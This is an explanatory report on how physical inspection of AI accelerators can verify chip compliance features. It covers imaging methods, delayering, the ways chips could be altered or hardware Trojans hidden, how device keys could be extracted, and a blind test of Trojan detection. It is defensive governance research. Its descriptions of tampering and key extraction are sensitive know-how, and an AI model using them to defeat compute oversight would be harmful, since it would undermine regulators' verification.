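# What physical inspection of AI accelerators can verify about chip compliance features

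## What are chip compliance features, and what would an inspector need to verify?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for training and running AI models, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU) made for data centres. Developers of the largest models use tens of thousands of them. Only a handful of companies design or manufacture accelerators, and the chips are physical objects that can be counted, shipped and locked up. Governments and researchers therefore see them as a practical means of checking whether developers and chip owners follow AI rules. Those rules include US export controls, which bar the sale of advanced chips to certain countries, and might one day include treaties that limit very large training runs.

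A compliance feature is a function in an AI accelerator, or in its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it), meant to show that the chip's owner is following a rule or to enforce that rule. For example, a chip might send a signed message that lets a regulator estimate the chip's location. The regulator can trust the message only if it can trust the chip that sent it, which is the reason for physical inspection. An inspector can image the chip, take it apart, measure it while it runs and trace where it came from. Writers on the subject call the party whose chips are being examined the prover and the party examining them the verifier.

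Estimates of how ready inspection is depend on what the inspector has to find out, since counting chips is easier than verifying what is inside them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often replace technical mechanisms that nobody has built yet, but they mainly have in mind inspectors who visit data centres, count chips and install cameras. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness and likewise classes on-site inspection as "currently deployable". Ansari also cites an auditing framework whose highest level includes destructive tests on sampled hardware, but the framework's developers consider that level not yet feasible.

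### Inside an accelerator

Nvidia's Rubin, a data-centre GPU that the company described in detail in 2026, is an example of the hardware an inspector would examine. On the outside is a circuit board with connectors and power components. The board carries the package, the housing that connects the silicon to the memory and the board. Nvidia says the GPU has 336 billion transistors on two compute dies. A die is a single piece of silicon holding circuits. Each compute die is around 800 square millimetres, about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026). SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, describes two further dies that handle the links to the central processor and to other GPUs.

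The memory adds 2.5 trillion transistors across eight sites, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*. Each site holds a stack of twelve dies, so one package contains roughly a hundred pieces of silicon. The previous generation, Blackwell Ultra, had 208 billion transistors outside its memory, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA details Blackwell Ultra GB300* (2025), and the H100 before that had 80 billion.

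The parts that matter for compliance take up very little of this hardware. The chip starts by running code from the boot ROM, a small memory whose contents are fixed during manufacture. The firmware that runs after it is kept in rewritable storage on or beside the chip. Fuses are microscopic links that the manufacturer can burn once to permanently record a value. According to Ansari, the H100's root of trust is anchored in keys fused into the GPU at manufacture. The root of trust is the small part of a chip that must behave correctly for all its other security checks to work.

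One such secret is the device key, a number stored in only one chip, which the chip uses to sign messages that prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart call protecting this key the main security issue for location checks, since anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, consider it safest for the chip to generate its own key, because a key made elsewhere and copied in has existed outside the chip.

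### Which features ship today

Secure boot and attestation are already on the market, and the H100 has both. Under secure boot, a chip runs each piece of firmware only if its digital signature is valid. An attestation is a signed report of what firmware the chip has loaded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that Rubin offers Confidential Computing, a set of functions, including secure boot, that shield a cloud customer's data from the cloud operator. It lists Huawei, Graphcore and Google among the other companies that have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing. All of these products serve customers who want protection from outsiders, but a compliance feature has to hold against the chip's own owner. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that anyone can assume the existing components will do so without new testing.

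Location verification ships as software. In December 2025, Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence for customers who wanted to monitor their own GPUs. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, newer firms that rent out GPUs, to run it. The US Commerce Department will use the results in audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and relies on server data and communication delays. The Chip Security Act, which would legally require location checks, was still a bill in mid-November, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In April, Ansari had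 rated such software checks "near-term", so they have moved quickly. Ansari put hardware versions with strong resistance to tampering among the features that still need research and development.

Usage reporting partly exists already. The H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic on its links and power draw, but engineers added them for debugging, and the user can reset them. O'Gara and colleagues say a compliance version would add meters beyond the owner's control, a count that survives loss of power, and a signature made with the device key. It might also have to report which other accelerators a chip is connected to, because one chip's total reveals little about a training run spread over thousands. Ansari cites an estimate that such metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips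 had it.

A usage licence lets a chip perform a set amount of computation, much like credit on a prepaid electricity meter. The regulator signs the licence, and the chip checks the signature, counts down, and slows or stops when the allowance runs out. Each licence names one device and carries a running number, so it works only once and only on that chip. Intel already sells a similar system, Intel On Demand, to unlock extra functions on its processors, but usage licences for AI accelerators remain a proposal. Petrie (2024) argued in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that firmware alone could deliver them within a year on chips with three common security features: firmware verification, protection against a return to older firmware, and secure permanent memory. Public documents suggest the H100 has all three. Petrie conceded that the scheme would remain vulnerable to physical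 attack without new hardware.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes fixing that weakness by building the lock into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small security blocks would sit among the ordinary circuits, each controlling a simple operation the chip needs. A block's allowance starts at zero when the power comes on, rises with each valid licence and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance is zero, the block stops the operation it controls. To use the chip without permission, someone would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the neighbouring circuits. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors in an H100.

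Ansari lists off-switches among the ideas that lack working prototypes, and Nvidia objects to them on principle. The company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and ...", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Petrie's design includes inspection from the start. Auditors would check that the layout lets the blocks control every path a computation could take, then take apart and image a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes.

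### Five claims an inspector might test

If a prover declares that its accelerators have secure boot, it is making at least five claims, and good evidence for one of them may not support another at all.

1. The feature is present. The chip contains the circuits and firmware that secure boot needs. Baker and colleagues warn that finding them is not enough, since a root of trust could be a decoy with no functional connection to the rest of the chip.
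2. The silicon matches its design. What the foundry (the factory that makes the silicon) produced is what the designer's layout files describe.
3. The feature works. Researchers have found flaws in Apple's boot ROM that no software update can repair. A chip with a flaw of that type can match its design perfectly, because the flaw is in the design.
4. Nobody has altered the feature since manufacture. Alteration can be as simple as turning off a secure boot that the vendor made optional. It can also be industrial: O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for data-centre use.
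5. Nothing hidden can override the feature. No other circuit or piece of firmware lets someone bypass the check.

To test whether silicon matches its design, an inspector needs a golden reference, which is a design file or chip trusted to be correct, such as the layout file the designer sent to the foundry. Searching for hidden overrides largely means searching for hardware Trojans, which are deliberate hidden changes to a chip's circuits. For example, an added circuit might let unsigned firmware through when it receives a secret signal. An inspection produces a false negative if it passes a chip containing that circuit, and a false positive if it reports a Trojan where a wire is only slightly too wide because of normal variation between chips of the same design.

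Both errors get worse as fleets grow and chips become more complex. If a test wrongly flags one chip in a thousand, a fleet of 100,000 will produce 100 false alarms. O'Gara and colleagues note that smaller features, more metal layers and advanced packaging make it harder for an attacker to find the right spot on a chip, but also harder for a defender to find what the attacker left there. A circuit of 40,000 transistors, the size of one of Petrie's security blocks, is about one part in eight million of Rubin's compute silicon.

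### Whom the verifier distrusts

In the simplest case, the verifier distrusts only the chip's owner, as when a US export official trusts Nvidia and its foundry but not a buyer abroad. The designer can then supply the layout files, a list of genuine device keys and the reference measurements, which are the expected fingerprints of approved firmware. Unused chips from the same production line can serve as golden references. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether the chip was altered after sale, and much depends on how much the owner will spend and risk. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a three-step scale: owners who spend little and greatly fear discovery, owners who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and owners who do not care who finds out. Ansari argues that the right standard is tamper evidence, comparable to the assurance that nuclear inspectors seek, rather than hardware that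 nobody can break. That standard works for owners who fear exposure but does little against those willing to break the rule openly.

If the verifier also distrusts the foundry, it can still use the design file as a golden reference, but it can't use the chips as one because they might all carry the same change. A valid signature also proves less, since a chip with a genuine device key can also contain a Trojan. The verifier therefore has to get its evidence from the silicon itself. Much hardware security research assumes an honest designer and an untrusted foundry.

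Under an agreement between the United States and China, the verifier might distrust the chip's designer too. A match between silicon and layout would then show only that the foundry copied the designer's layout faithfully, including any backdoors. Baker and colleagues note that the verifier would also have to search the disclosed design for weaknesses and could no longer rely on the designer's reference measurements. The two sides might instead produce their own measurements by simulating a compliant start-up together. Someone would have to revoke the designer's usual authority to sign firmware updates. The published performance figures might be false as well. The working paper lists checking a scanned chip layout against the code its designers generated it from as an unsolved problem, and adds that most of its open problems had received little or no work by early 2025.

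### Why RAND doubts the present features

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, give six reasons to doubt that the security features of current and next-generation accelerators would withstand attacks by a determined state. They drew on published work and 18 expert interviews.

Hardware protections have a mixed track record. Individual researchers on small budgets have defeated those of leading companies, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high-level certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust products. Much of this evidence comes from central processors, phones and consoles, but the paper's list of companies whose secure boot has failed also includes Nvidia. Some products have become harder to break. For example, publicly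 known methods now defeat an iPhone's protections only if its software is years out of date.

Another complaint is that chip companies seldom invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and that Nvidia had no programme that paid outsiders for reporting flaws. Nvidia's GPUs also lack a region devoted only to security and rely instead on a processor with wider duties. However, the H100 passed validation at Level 2 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a page by Corsec, the consultancy that worked on the validation. That shows some outside scrutiny, but the Intel module also had a certificate, and O'Gara and colleagues take the stricter Levels 3 and 4 as the starting point for protecting AI hardware.

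The other four reasons would apply to any high-performance chip. Security measures can slow a chip and delay its release, and customers pay for speed. The verifier may distrust the companies that design and make the chip. The chip also spends its working life on premises that the prover controls, although tamper-evident cameras might help. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing features may still prove secure enough. If they don't, an update can fix some firmware flaws, but hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023. Replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion.

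## What can be seen without damaging the chip?

Inspectors can return a chip if they don't damage it. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that non-destructive imaging would in theory let a verifier check every chip instead of a sample. However, existing methods either have limited resolution or need a synchrotron, a ring-shaped machine the size of a large building that produces very intense X-rays.

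The resolution an inspector needs depends on the size of what they are looking for. A micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre, and a nanometre is a thousandth of a micrometre. The smallest solder bumps in an accelerator package are around 10 to 30 micrometres across. Nvidia's Rubin has about 210 transistors per square micrometre of compute silicon, based on its published transistor count and die size, so each transistor takes up an area roughly 70 nanometres wide on average. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) puts the spacing of the finest wires in leading processors at tens of nanometres. Manufacturers also name each generation of chip technology after a length, such as 28 nanometres. That length no longer corresponds to any particular part of the chip, but a smaller number means more tightly packed circuits.

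### Ultrasound

An acoustic microscope sends short pulses of ultrasound into a part and records the echoes. Sound reflects wherever one material meets another. The delay of an echo gives the depth of the boundary, and its strength depends on how much the two materials differ. Air gaps reflect especially strongly, so the method is good at finding layers that have separated.

Higher-frequency ultrasound shows finer detail but penetrates less deeply. According to *Mechanical-Diode based Ultrasonic Atomic Force Microscopies* (2019), ultrasound at 2 to 10 megahertz resolves details of about a millimetre, while at gigahertz frequencies it may penetrate only a few micrometres. *Reliability studies of electronic components for the operation at cryogenic temperature* (2019) used 15 megahertz as a compromise between detail and depth when looking inside electronic components. The 55-megahertz instrument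 in *A versatile scanning acoustic platform* (2009) has a focal spot 25 micrometres wide.

On Rubin, a spot of that width would cover about 100,000 transistors, so ultrasound can't be used to examine circuits. It could show whether the large pieces of a package are properly joined. The memory is harder to inspect because each stack has twelve dies, and every boundary between them reflects part of the sound and weakens the rest. None of these three works reports tests on an accelerator or a memory stack.

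### X-ray images of boards and packages

Metal absorbs X-rays well and silicon hardly absorbs them, so an ordinary X-ray image shows solder, wires and the outlines of components. This can be enough to reveal an extra chip on a circuit board. Such an image shows little of the transistors on a die, as Huang (2023) notes in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*. In computed tomography (CT), the operator rotates the part to take X-ray images from many angles, and a computer combines them into a three-dimensional model.

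*Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a CT scan of the Nvidia Tesla P100, a data-centre GPU from 2016. The P100's dies sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose fine wiring connects the processor to its memory. At a resolution of 0.7 micrometres, the scan showed the bumps under the dies and the vertical connections through the interposer, but did not resolve the interposer's horizontal wiring. Large solder bumps tend to distort the image around them because they are dense and absorb X-rays unevenly.

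Yahyaei and colleagues do not say whether they scanned a whole package or a piece of one. This matters because a large package needs room to rotate fully without hitting the X-ray source, so the source must be further away, which blurs the image. When they simulated inspection on a production line, with the source 15 centimetres from the package, the resolution was about 7 micrometres. They recommend that a feature be two to three times the resolution for an inspector to judge its condition. Here that means 14 to 21 micrometres, about the size of one of the small bumps.

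Their simulations tested whether an inspector could tell a defective bump from sound ones. Bump height mattered most, followed by interposer thickness. Packages are also becoming harder to inspect as manufacturers adopt finer wiring and new ways of bonding dies. The work covered manufacturing defects and did not test whether a scan would reveal tampering.

### Infrared light through the back of the die

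High-performance processors usually lie face down in their packages, with the circuits towards the board and the plain back of the silicon on top. Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths between 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres. Huang's method, IRIS (Infra-Red, In Situ), shines infrared light through the back of the chip. The light reflects off the metal layers closest to the transistors, and a digital camera without the usual infrared-blocking filter records it. Huang writes that a suitable entry-level camera costs about $180, while a laboratory microscope for the same kind of imaging costs roughly a million dollars.

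Huang photographed two chips. The first, the BCM5976 touchscreen controller from older iPhones, was still on its circuit board. The image showed data converters, blocks of memory and a large area of general logic. The second was the Armada610, an 8-millimetre-wide chip made with 55-nanometre technology. At 1.13 micrometres per pixel, close to the limit for this light, Huang could make out memory blocks, the amplifiers that read them and the large transistors that drive the chip's external connections, but ordinary logic gates blurred into a texture. A typical gate in a 28-nanometre chip is about 0.8 micrometres tall, which is less than one pixel at that scale, and on Rubin one such pixel would cover around 270 transistors.

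Huang showed what IRIS images look like but did not test the method on an altered chip, so there are no detection rates. Huang argues that IRIS can rule out medium and large additions, but accepts that it would miss a Trojan made only by changing the doping, the impurities that determine how silicon conducts. To catch smaller additions, Huang suggests combining the images with a self-test built into the chip, because any circuit that faked the answers to a good self-test would have to be large enough to show up. For a 28-nanometre chip, Huang estimates that such a circuit would take up several square micrometres and visibly change the reflected light.

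Petrie's proposed security blocks would each cover about 190 square micrometres at Rubin's average density, far more than Huang's estimate. Even so, a block surrounded by similar logic might not stand out, and nobody has published a test of this on an accelerator.

Memory is easier to check. A hidden block of memory could hold malicious code, but Huang notes that even the smallest blocks are far larger than the finest detail an infrared image can show. An inspector can therefore count them and set an upper limit on how much memory the chip contains. Huang is describing the Baochip-1x, whose design is open to users. With a closed design, the inspector does not know what should be there, so on an accelerator the count would be useful only alongside the designer's layout. Huang writes in *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* that makers of security chips do not help users inspect them.

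IRIS works on a finished product only if the back of the silicon is exposed, so an accelerator's cooling system and any lid or heat spreader have to come off first. Large dies also take many photographs. *Automated Stitching of Chip Images* (Huang, 2024) describes a microscope whose images each cover a patch 0.8 millimetres wide, so one Rubin compute die would need more than a thousand. The light reflects off the first metal it reaches, so the top die in a memory stack would largely hide the eleven below it, and a compute die would hide the interposer.

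### Laser snapshots of a powered chip

Laser logic state imaging also works through the back of the silicon, but it shows which transistors are switched on. The operator stops the chip's clock, makes the supply voltage ripple slightly and scans a laser across the chip. The ripple changes the charge inside each transistor, and therefore the light it reflects, by an amount that depends on whether the transistor is on or off. The method can therefore reveal a dormant Trojan without triggering it.

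Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021), in *Trojan Awakener*, tested this technique on three field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the user can rewire by loading a new configuration. Two were Xilinx chips, one made with 28-nanometre technology and the other with 20-nanometre, and the third was a 28-nanometre chip from Microchip. The researchers took a snapshot of a known configuration, made a change, took another snapshot and subtracted one from the other.

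On all three chips, they could detect a change to a few bits in a single logic element. On the 28-nanometre Xilinx chip, they also detected a rerouted signal and two Trojans based on public benchmarks. One added six logic gates, and the other included a counter with 15 states. They saw no clear difference between two snapshots of the unaltered design.

These are the strongest detection results for any method in this section, but the experimenters knew what they had changed and did not report error rates over many chips. They changed only an FPGA's configuration, not its silicon. Krachenfels and colleagues argue that the method should also work on chips with fixed circuits, by comparing the position of every transistor with the layout file, and that it might expose changes in doping, but they had no such altered chips to test. They expect it to miss changes that affect only the metal wiring,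 unless those changes alter the reflected light.

The laser spot was at least 1 micrometre wide, much larger than a transistor. It still gave useful results on small circuits because the scanner moves in steps of a few nanometres, so neighbouring readings overlap. A solid immersion lens, a hemisphere that touches the back of the silicon, can narrow the spot to 250 nanometres. Intel has used laser logic state imaging on a test chip made with 14-nanometre technology. Covering a whole chip at high resolution is harder. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) describes the combination of resolution and speed needed to verify a foundry's work as extremely challenging.

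Krachenfels and colleagues call their approach non-invasive. They did not have to thin the silicon, but they had to remove the lid from the Microchip device, unsolder capacitors from all three boards and power the two Xilinx chips externally. They suggest that board designers could add switches to disconnect the capacitors during an inspection. Nobody has published an attempt to use this approach on an accelerator. The accelerator would probably need similar preparation, and the inspector would have to halt it in exactly the same state as the reference chip.

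A prover might also refuse this kind of imaging because it might let an inspector learn a device key. In earlier work, Krachenfels and others used it to recover a secret key from a microcontroller's memory.

### X-rays fine enough to show the wiring

Commercial CT scanners typically resolve 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026). *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* explains that the number of X-ray photons needed to image a given volume rises with the inverse fourth power of the resolution. Halving the size of the smallest visible detail therefore takes sixteen times as many photons.

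Fonseca and colleagues, most of them at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, built a tabletop instrument that reached a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres on a chip made with 130-nanometre technology. Before scanning the chip, they ground it down to six circuit layers, with a total thickness of 3.3 micrometres, on 8.6 micrometres of silicon. The scan covered an area of about 25 by 10 micrometres and took just over ten hours, compared with 240 hours using their previous detector. They estimate that a similar image could be made in two hours.

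The sharpest X-ray images come from ptychography at synchrotrons. No existing X-ray lens can focus well enough to resolve structures a few nanometres across, so the operator moves the sample through the beam in tiny steps, with each illuminated spot overlapping the last. A detector records the scattering pattern at each step, and a computer works out the structure that best fits all the patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

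A 2017 paper in *Nature*, *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits*, reported a resolution of 14.6 nanometres. One of its samples came from a shop-bought Intel Pentium processor made with 22-nanometre technology. In 2024 the same laboratory, at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, reached 4 nanometres on a sample from a commercial AMD processor (eeNews Europe, *4nm 3D chip X-ray sets world record*). That was sharp enough to show individual transistors.

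Both samples were fragments of chips. The Intel sample was a pillar 10 micrometres wide. The AMD sample was less than 5 micrometres wide, and the researchers cut it out with an ion beam, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. X-raying a fragment leaves it intact, but cutting it out destroys the chip, as members of the laboratory acknowledge in the trade journal Electronic Device Failure Analysis.

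A variant called ptychographic laminography doesn't require cutting out a fragment. The operator tilts the flat chip and rotates it, so the beam never passes through it edge-on. The researchers used this method on a chip made with 16-nanometre technology. They scanned an area 0.3 millimetres square at a resolution of 500 nanometres in 30 hours, then a region 40 micrometres across at 18.9 nanometres in about two days. As an early test, they put a small flaw into the design file for the wiring layer closest to the silicon. Levi and Aeppli say the mismatch between the file and the scan was immediately obvious. This is encouraging, but the researchers tested only one flaw, which they had planted themselves, and it was in the file rather than the chip.

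Tilting also leaves some features ambiguous in depth, because the beam cannot reach the chip from every direction. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) found this problem with a 16-nanometre chip.

Laminography still requires thinning the chip, although it is called "non-destructive". The X-rays penetrate only about 30 micrometres, so the researchers polished the silicon down to 20. For an accelerator, that would mean removing the compute die from its package and separating it from its memory, after which the accelerator could hardly be returned to service. A stack of twelve memory dies is far too thick to image whole.

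A Rubin compute die is also too large for the laminography instrument to scan at once. The instrument can scan at most 12 by 12 millimetres, according to *LamNI*, which is less than a fifth of the die's area. Scanning the whole die at the finer resolution would take about 3,500 years, at two days for each 40-micrometre region.

Brighter X-rays would make scans much faster. The laboratory expected a synchrotron upgrade to provide about 40 times as much usable X-ray light, and further equipment changes might raise the total gain to 10,000 times, according to Electronic Device Failure Analysis. If scans sped up in proportion, the 3,500 years would fall to about 90 years with the synchrotron upgrade and about four months with the further changes. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reported that the measurements for the 4-nanometre image, which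 took 40 hours, might take one.

The upgrade has since taken place, and Holler (2026), a physicist at the laboratory, has described the new optics and a fast shutter designed for the stronger beam. But Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) wrote in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that X-ray imaging at this resolution was still too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They are working on faster scans that take advantage of a chip's regular layers and reduce the radiation that can damage it.

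Because few synchrotrons exist, a chip may have to travel far to be scanned. Huang warns that many people handle the chip on the way there and back. Someone could alter or swap it after the scan. No one has published a ptychographic scan of an AI accelerator.

### Which parts of an accelerator are within reach

The table sets the main parts of an accelerator beside the methods that could show them.

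| Part | Approximate size | Method | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added chip on the board | Millimetres | X-ray image | Little or none |
| Bumps and vertical connections in the package | 10 to 100 micrometres | X-ray CT | Little or none, but large packages blur the image |
| Memory and other large circuit blocks | Tens of micrometres or more | Infrared imaging | Remove the cooler and any lid |
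| On or off state of small groups of transistors | 0.25 to 1 micrometre | Laser logic state imaging | Remove the cooler, any lid and some capacitors; halt the chip |
| Fine wiring | Tens of nanometres | Ptychographic laminography | Take the die out of its package and thin it |
| Single transistors | About 70 nanometres, including the space around them | Ptychographic tomography | Cut a fragment out of the die |

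Of these results, only the CT scan of bumps and vertical connections comes from an accelerator. The rest come from smaller chips or from fragments.

Device keys and firmware are missing from the table because they are data, and most of these methods show only structure. An infrared image can show a block of memory but not the firmware stored in it. Laser imaging can read some stored values, but no published test has used it to recover a key or firmware from an accelerator. To check every gate on a die, an inspector still has to take the chip apart and image it layer by layer with a scanning electron microscope.

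## What can be seen by taking a chip apart?

A scanning electron microscope (SEM) sweeps a narrow beam of electrons across a surface and builds an image from the electrons that come back. It can show structures far too small to see with visible light, but only if they lie at or just below the surface. To see a chip's circuits, an inspector therefore has to remove whatever covers them, which permanently disables the chip. The inspector can then compare the circuits with the design gate by gate.

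### Opening the package and exposing the circuits

*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 publications on hardware reverse engineering, which means recovering a circuit from a finished product. The process it describes starts with removing the package. Technicians usually dissolve plastic packages in acid. Some advanced packages hold several dies under a metal lid, which technicians mill off. At this point they often sacrifice one chip, cutting straight down through it to see the material and thickness of each layer, so they know how to remove the layers from the next chip.

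The transistors lie at the bottom of the die, in the silicon. Above them are layers of metal wiring, separated by insulation and joined by small vertical connections called vias. Delayering means removing these layers one at a time and imaging each newly exposed surface. Technicians dissolve the material with liquid chemicals, polish it away or bombard it with ions. They have to keep the surface flat, because uneven removal leaves residue in some places and wears through the layer in others. They also have to stop before they damage the layer below.

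An inspector who only needs to see the transistors can reach them from the back of the chip, through the plain silicon, without removing the wiring. *EVHA* (Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues, 2022) describes milling away most of the silicon, which is fast but leaves scratches, and then slowly polishing the rest until the surface is smooth. This requires one round of preparation instead of one for every layer, but it doesn't show where the upper wiring runs.

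An SEM can view only a small part of a die at a time, so the operator photographs each layer as a grid of slightly overlapping tiles. Software then matches the overlaps to join the tiles into one picture. If the operator images several layers, the software also has to align them so that each via meets the correct wires.

### With a layout file and without one

Inspection is much easier if the designer supplies the layout file. Most digital logic consists of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as a logic gate or a one-bit memory element. The designer picks them from a library for the foundry's manufacturing process, and design software places them in rows. Filler cells, which perform no logic, take up the gaps. The layout file gives the type and position of every cell, so the inspector knows what each patch of silicon should look like and only has to find any that differ.

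Without a layout file, the inspector has to recover the whole circuit. Software identifies every wire, via and transistor in the images, follows the connections from layer to layer and produces a netlist, which is a list of the chip's gates and how they connect. Someone then has to work out what those gates do. Al Hasan and colleagues say successfully reverse engineering a chip can take months.

Early mistakes carry through to the final netlist. A speck of dust may hide a via, or residue may look like a wire, so the netlist may omit a real connection or include a false one. Karadağ and colleagues say that perfect results require several samples of the same chip, and that in practice people will have to correct some of the output by hand. Recognition software also tends to do badly on chips unlike those in its training data, because materials, shapes and image quality vary so much. *SAMSEM*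 describes an attempt to fix this by adapting an image model from Meta using SEM images of 48 metal layers from 14 chips. The RESEC project aims to develop a complete process for chips made with 40-nanometre technology or smaller, according to *Physical and Functional Reverse Engineering Challenges for Advanced Semiconductor Solutions*.

Other people's methods are hard to reuse. Karadağ and colleagues spent more than six months testing the 30 tools and datasets that researchers had released with their papers, and could reproduce the key results with only seven.

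A verifier that distrusts the chip's designer as well as the foundry also needs to check whether the layout matches the designer's disclosed code. Baker and colleagues suggest either extracting the circuit from the images or re-running the design software on the disclosed code and comparing the layouts. Re-running the software takes a lot of computing, since work on one modern chip can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, and the software may not produce the same layout twice.

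### A blind test on four chips

In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues published *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, the most complete public test of comparing chips with their layout files. They assumed that the design was clean and that any tampering happened during manufacturing or transport.

Moos had designed four chips for a doctorate and had them manufactured at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. The researchers couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so Moos altered the design files, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. The effect on the comparison is the same, because the chip and the file differ either way. Each file had ten changes. In four places, the chip contained a logic cell where the altered file showed only filler, as if a foundry had added logic. In the other six, the chip contained a different logic cell from the one in the file. Moos's colleagues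 searched for the changes without knowing where they were or exactly what to look for.

The researchers milled the packages open, etched away the silicon from the back and took several thousand SEM images of the cells. Their software aligned the images with the layout file, corrected slight distortions caused by joining the image tiles, and cut out each cell. To find added logic, it searched for vias where the file showed filler. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with another cell on the same chip that had the same label, so the researchers did not need a separate golden chip.

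| Technology | Area imaged | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False positives | Imaging time | Software time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.09 mm² | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 1.85 mm² | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 1.05 mm² | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 0.96 mm² | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

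The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also wrongly flagged 517 of the 3.4 million cells, or about one in 6,600. Because real changes were so rare, this still meant about 14 false positives for every change found. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false positives. On the 28-nanometre chip, a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum.

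Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, told COMPAMED, a medical technology trade fair, that people could quickly sort out a few dozen false positives by hand. Becker thought a better microscope or software might have caught the missed changes, but said such a microscope would cost several million dollars. Becker considered the procedure worthwhile only if there was already a concrete suspicion, because it is complex, expensive and destructive.

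The results for added cells are encouraging, since Becker also regards added logic as the most likely form of Trojan. The results for replaced cells are less certain because each chip had only six. Finding three of the six at 28 nanometres is compatible with a true detection rate between about 12% and 88%. The team also placed the changes at random, whereas a capable attacker would choose changes that are hard to see.

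The test left out some parts of a chip that matter for compliance. The published layout files cover only the standard cells, according to the dataset's description, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*. A boot ROM and fuses are not standard cells, so the detection rates don't apply to changes in them. The team also imaged only the lowest layer, so it would have missed a wire rerouted in a higher layer.

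### Poor images or similar cells?

The misses at 28 nanometres may have occurred because the images of the smallest chip were noisier, which better equipment could fix. The cells might also look more alike at that size, which would remain a problem even with perfect images. Dorschel and colleagues re-examined the same images to find out which explanation was right.

They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias, which show up as bright dots. For each type of cell, they aligned 50 examples from the chip and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which gave a map of where the vias should be. This removed nearly all the noise, because a stray bright speck on one cell rarely appears in the same place on the others.

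They then compared the maps of cells that had the same width but did different things. Two vias match if they are closer together than half the chip's minimum feature spacing. The similarity score is the share of vias that match. For example, if two cells have 16 vias in total and 12 match, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the method can't tell the cells apart.

The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the 90-, 65- and 40-nanometre chips and 0.5 on the 28-nanometre chip. Five pairs of cells on the 28-nanometre chip scored exactly 1, as did one pair each on the 90- and 40-nanometre chips. The closest pair on the 65-nanometre chip scored 0.97. In most of these pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs. For instance, an inverter flips a signal and a buffer passes it on unchanged, yet the two can have identical via patterns.

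The averaging had already removed most of the noise, so sharper images of the same kind would not separate the identical pairs. Dorschel and colleagues concluded that better equipment would help but could not solve the problem alone, because part of it comes from how the cells are designed.

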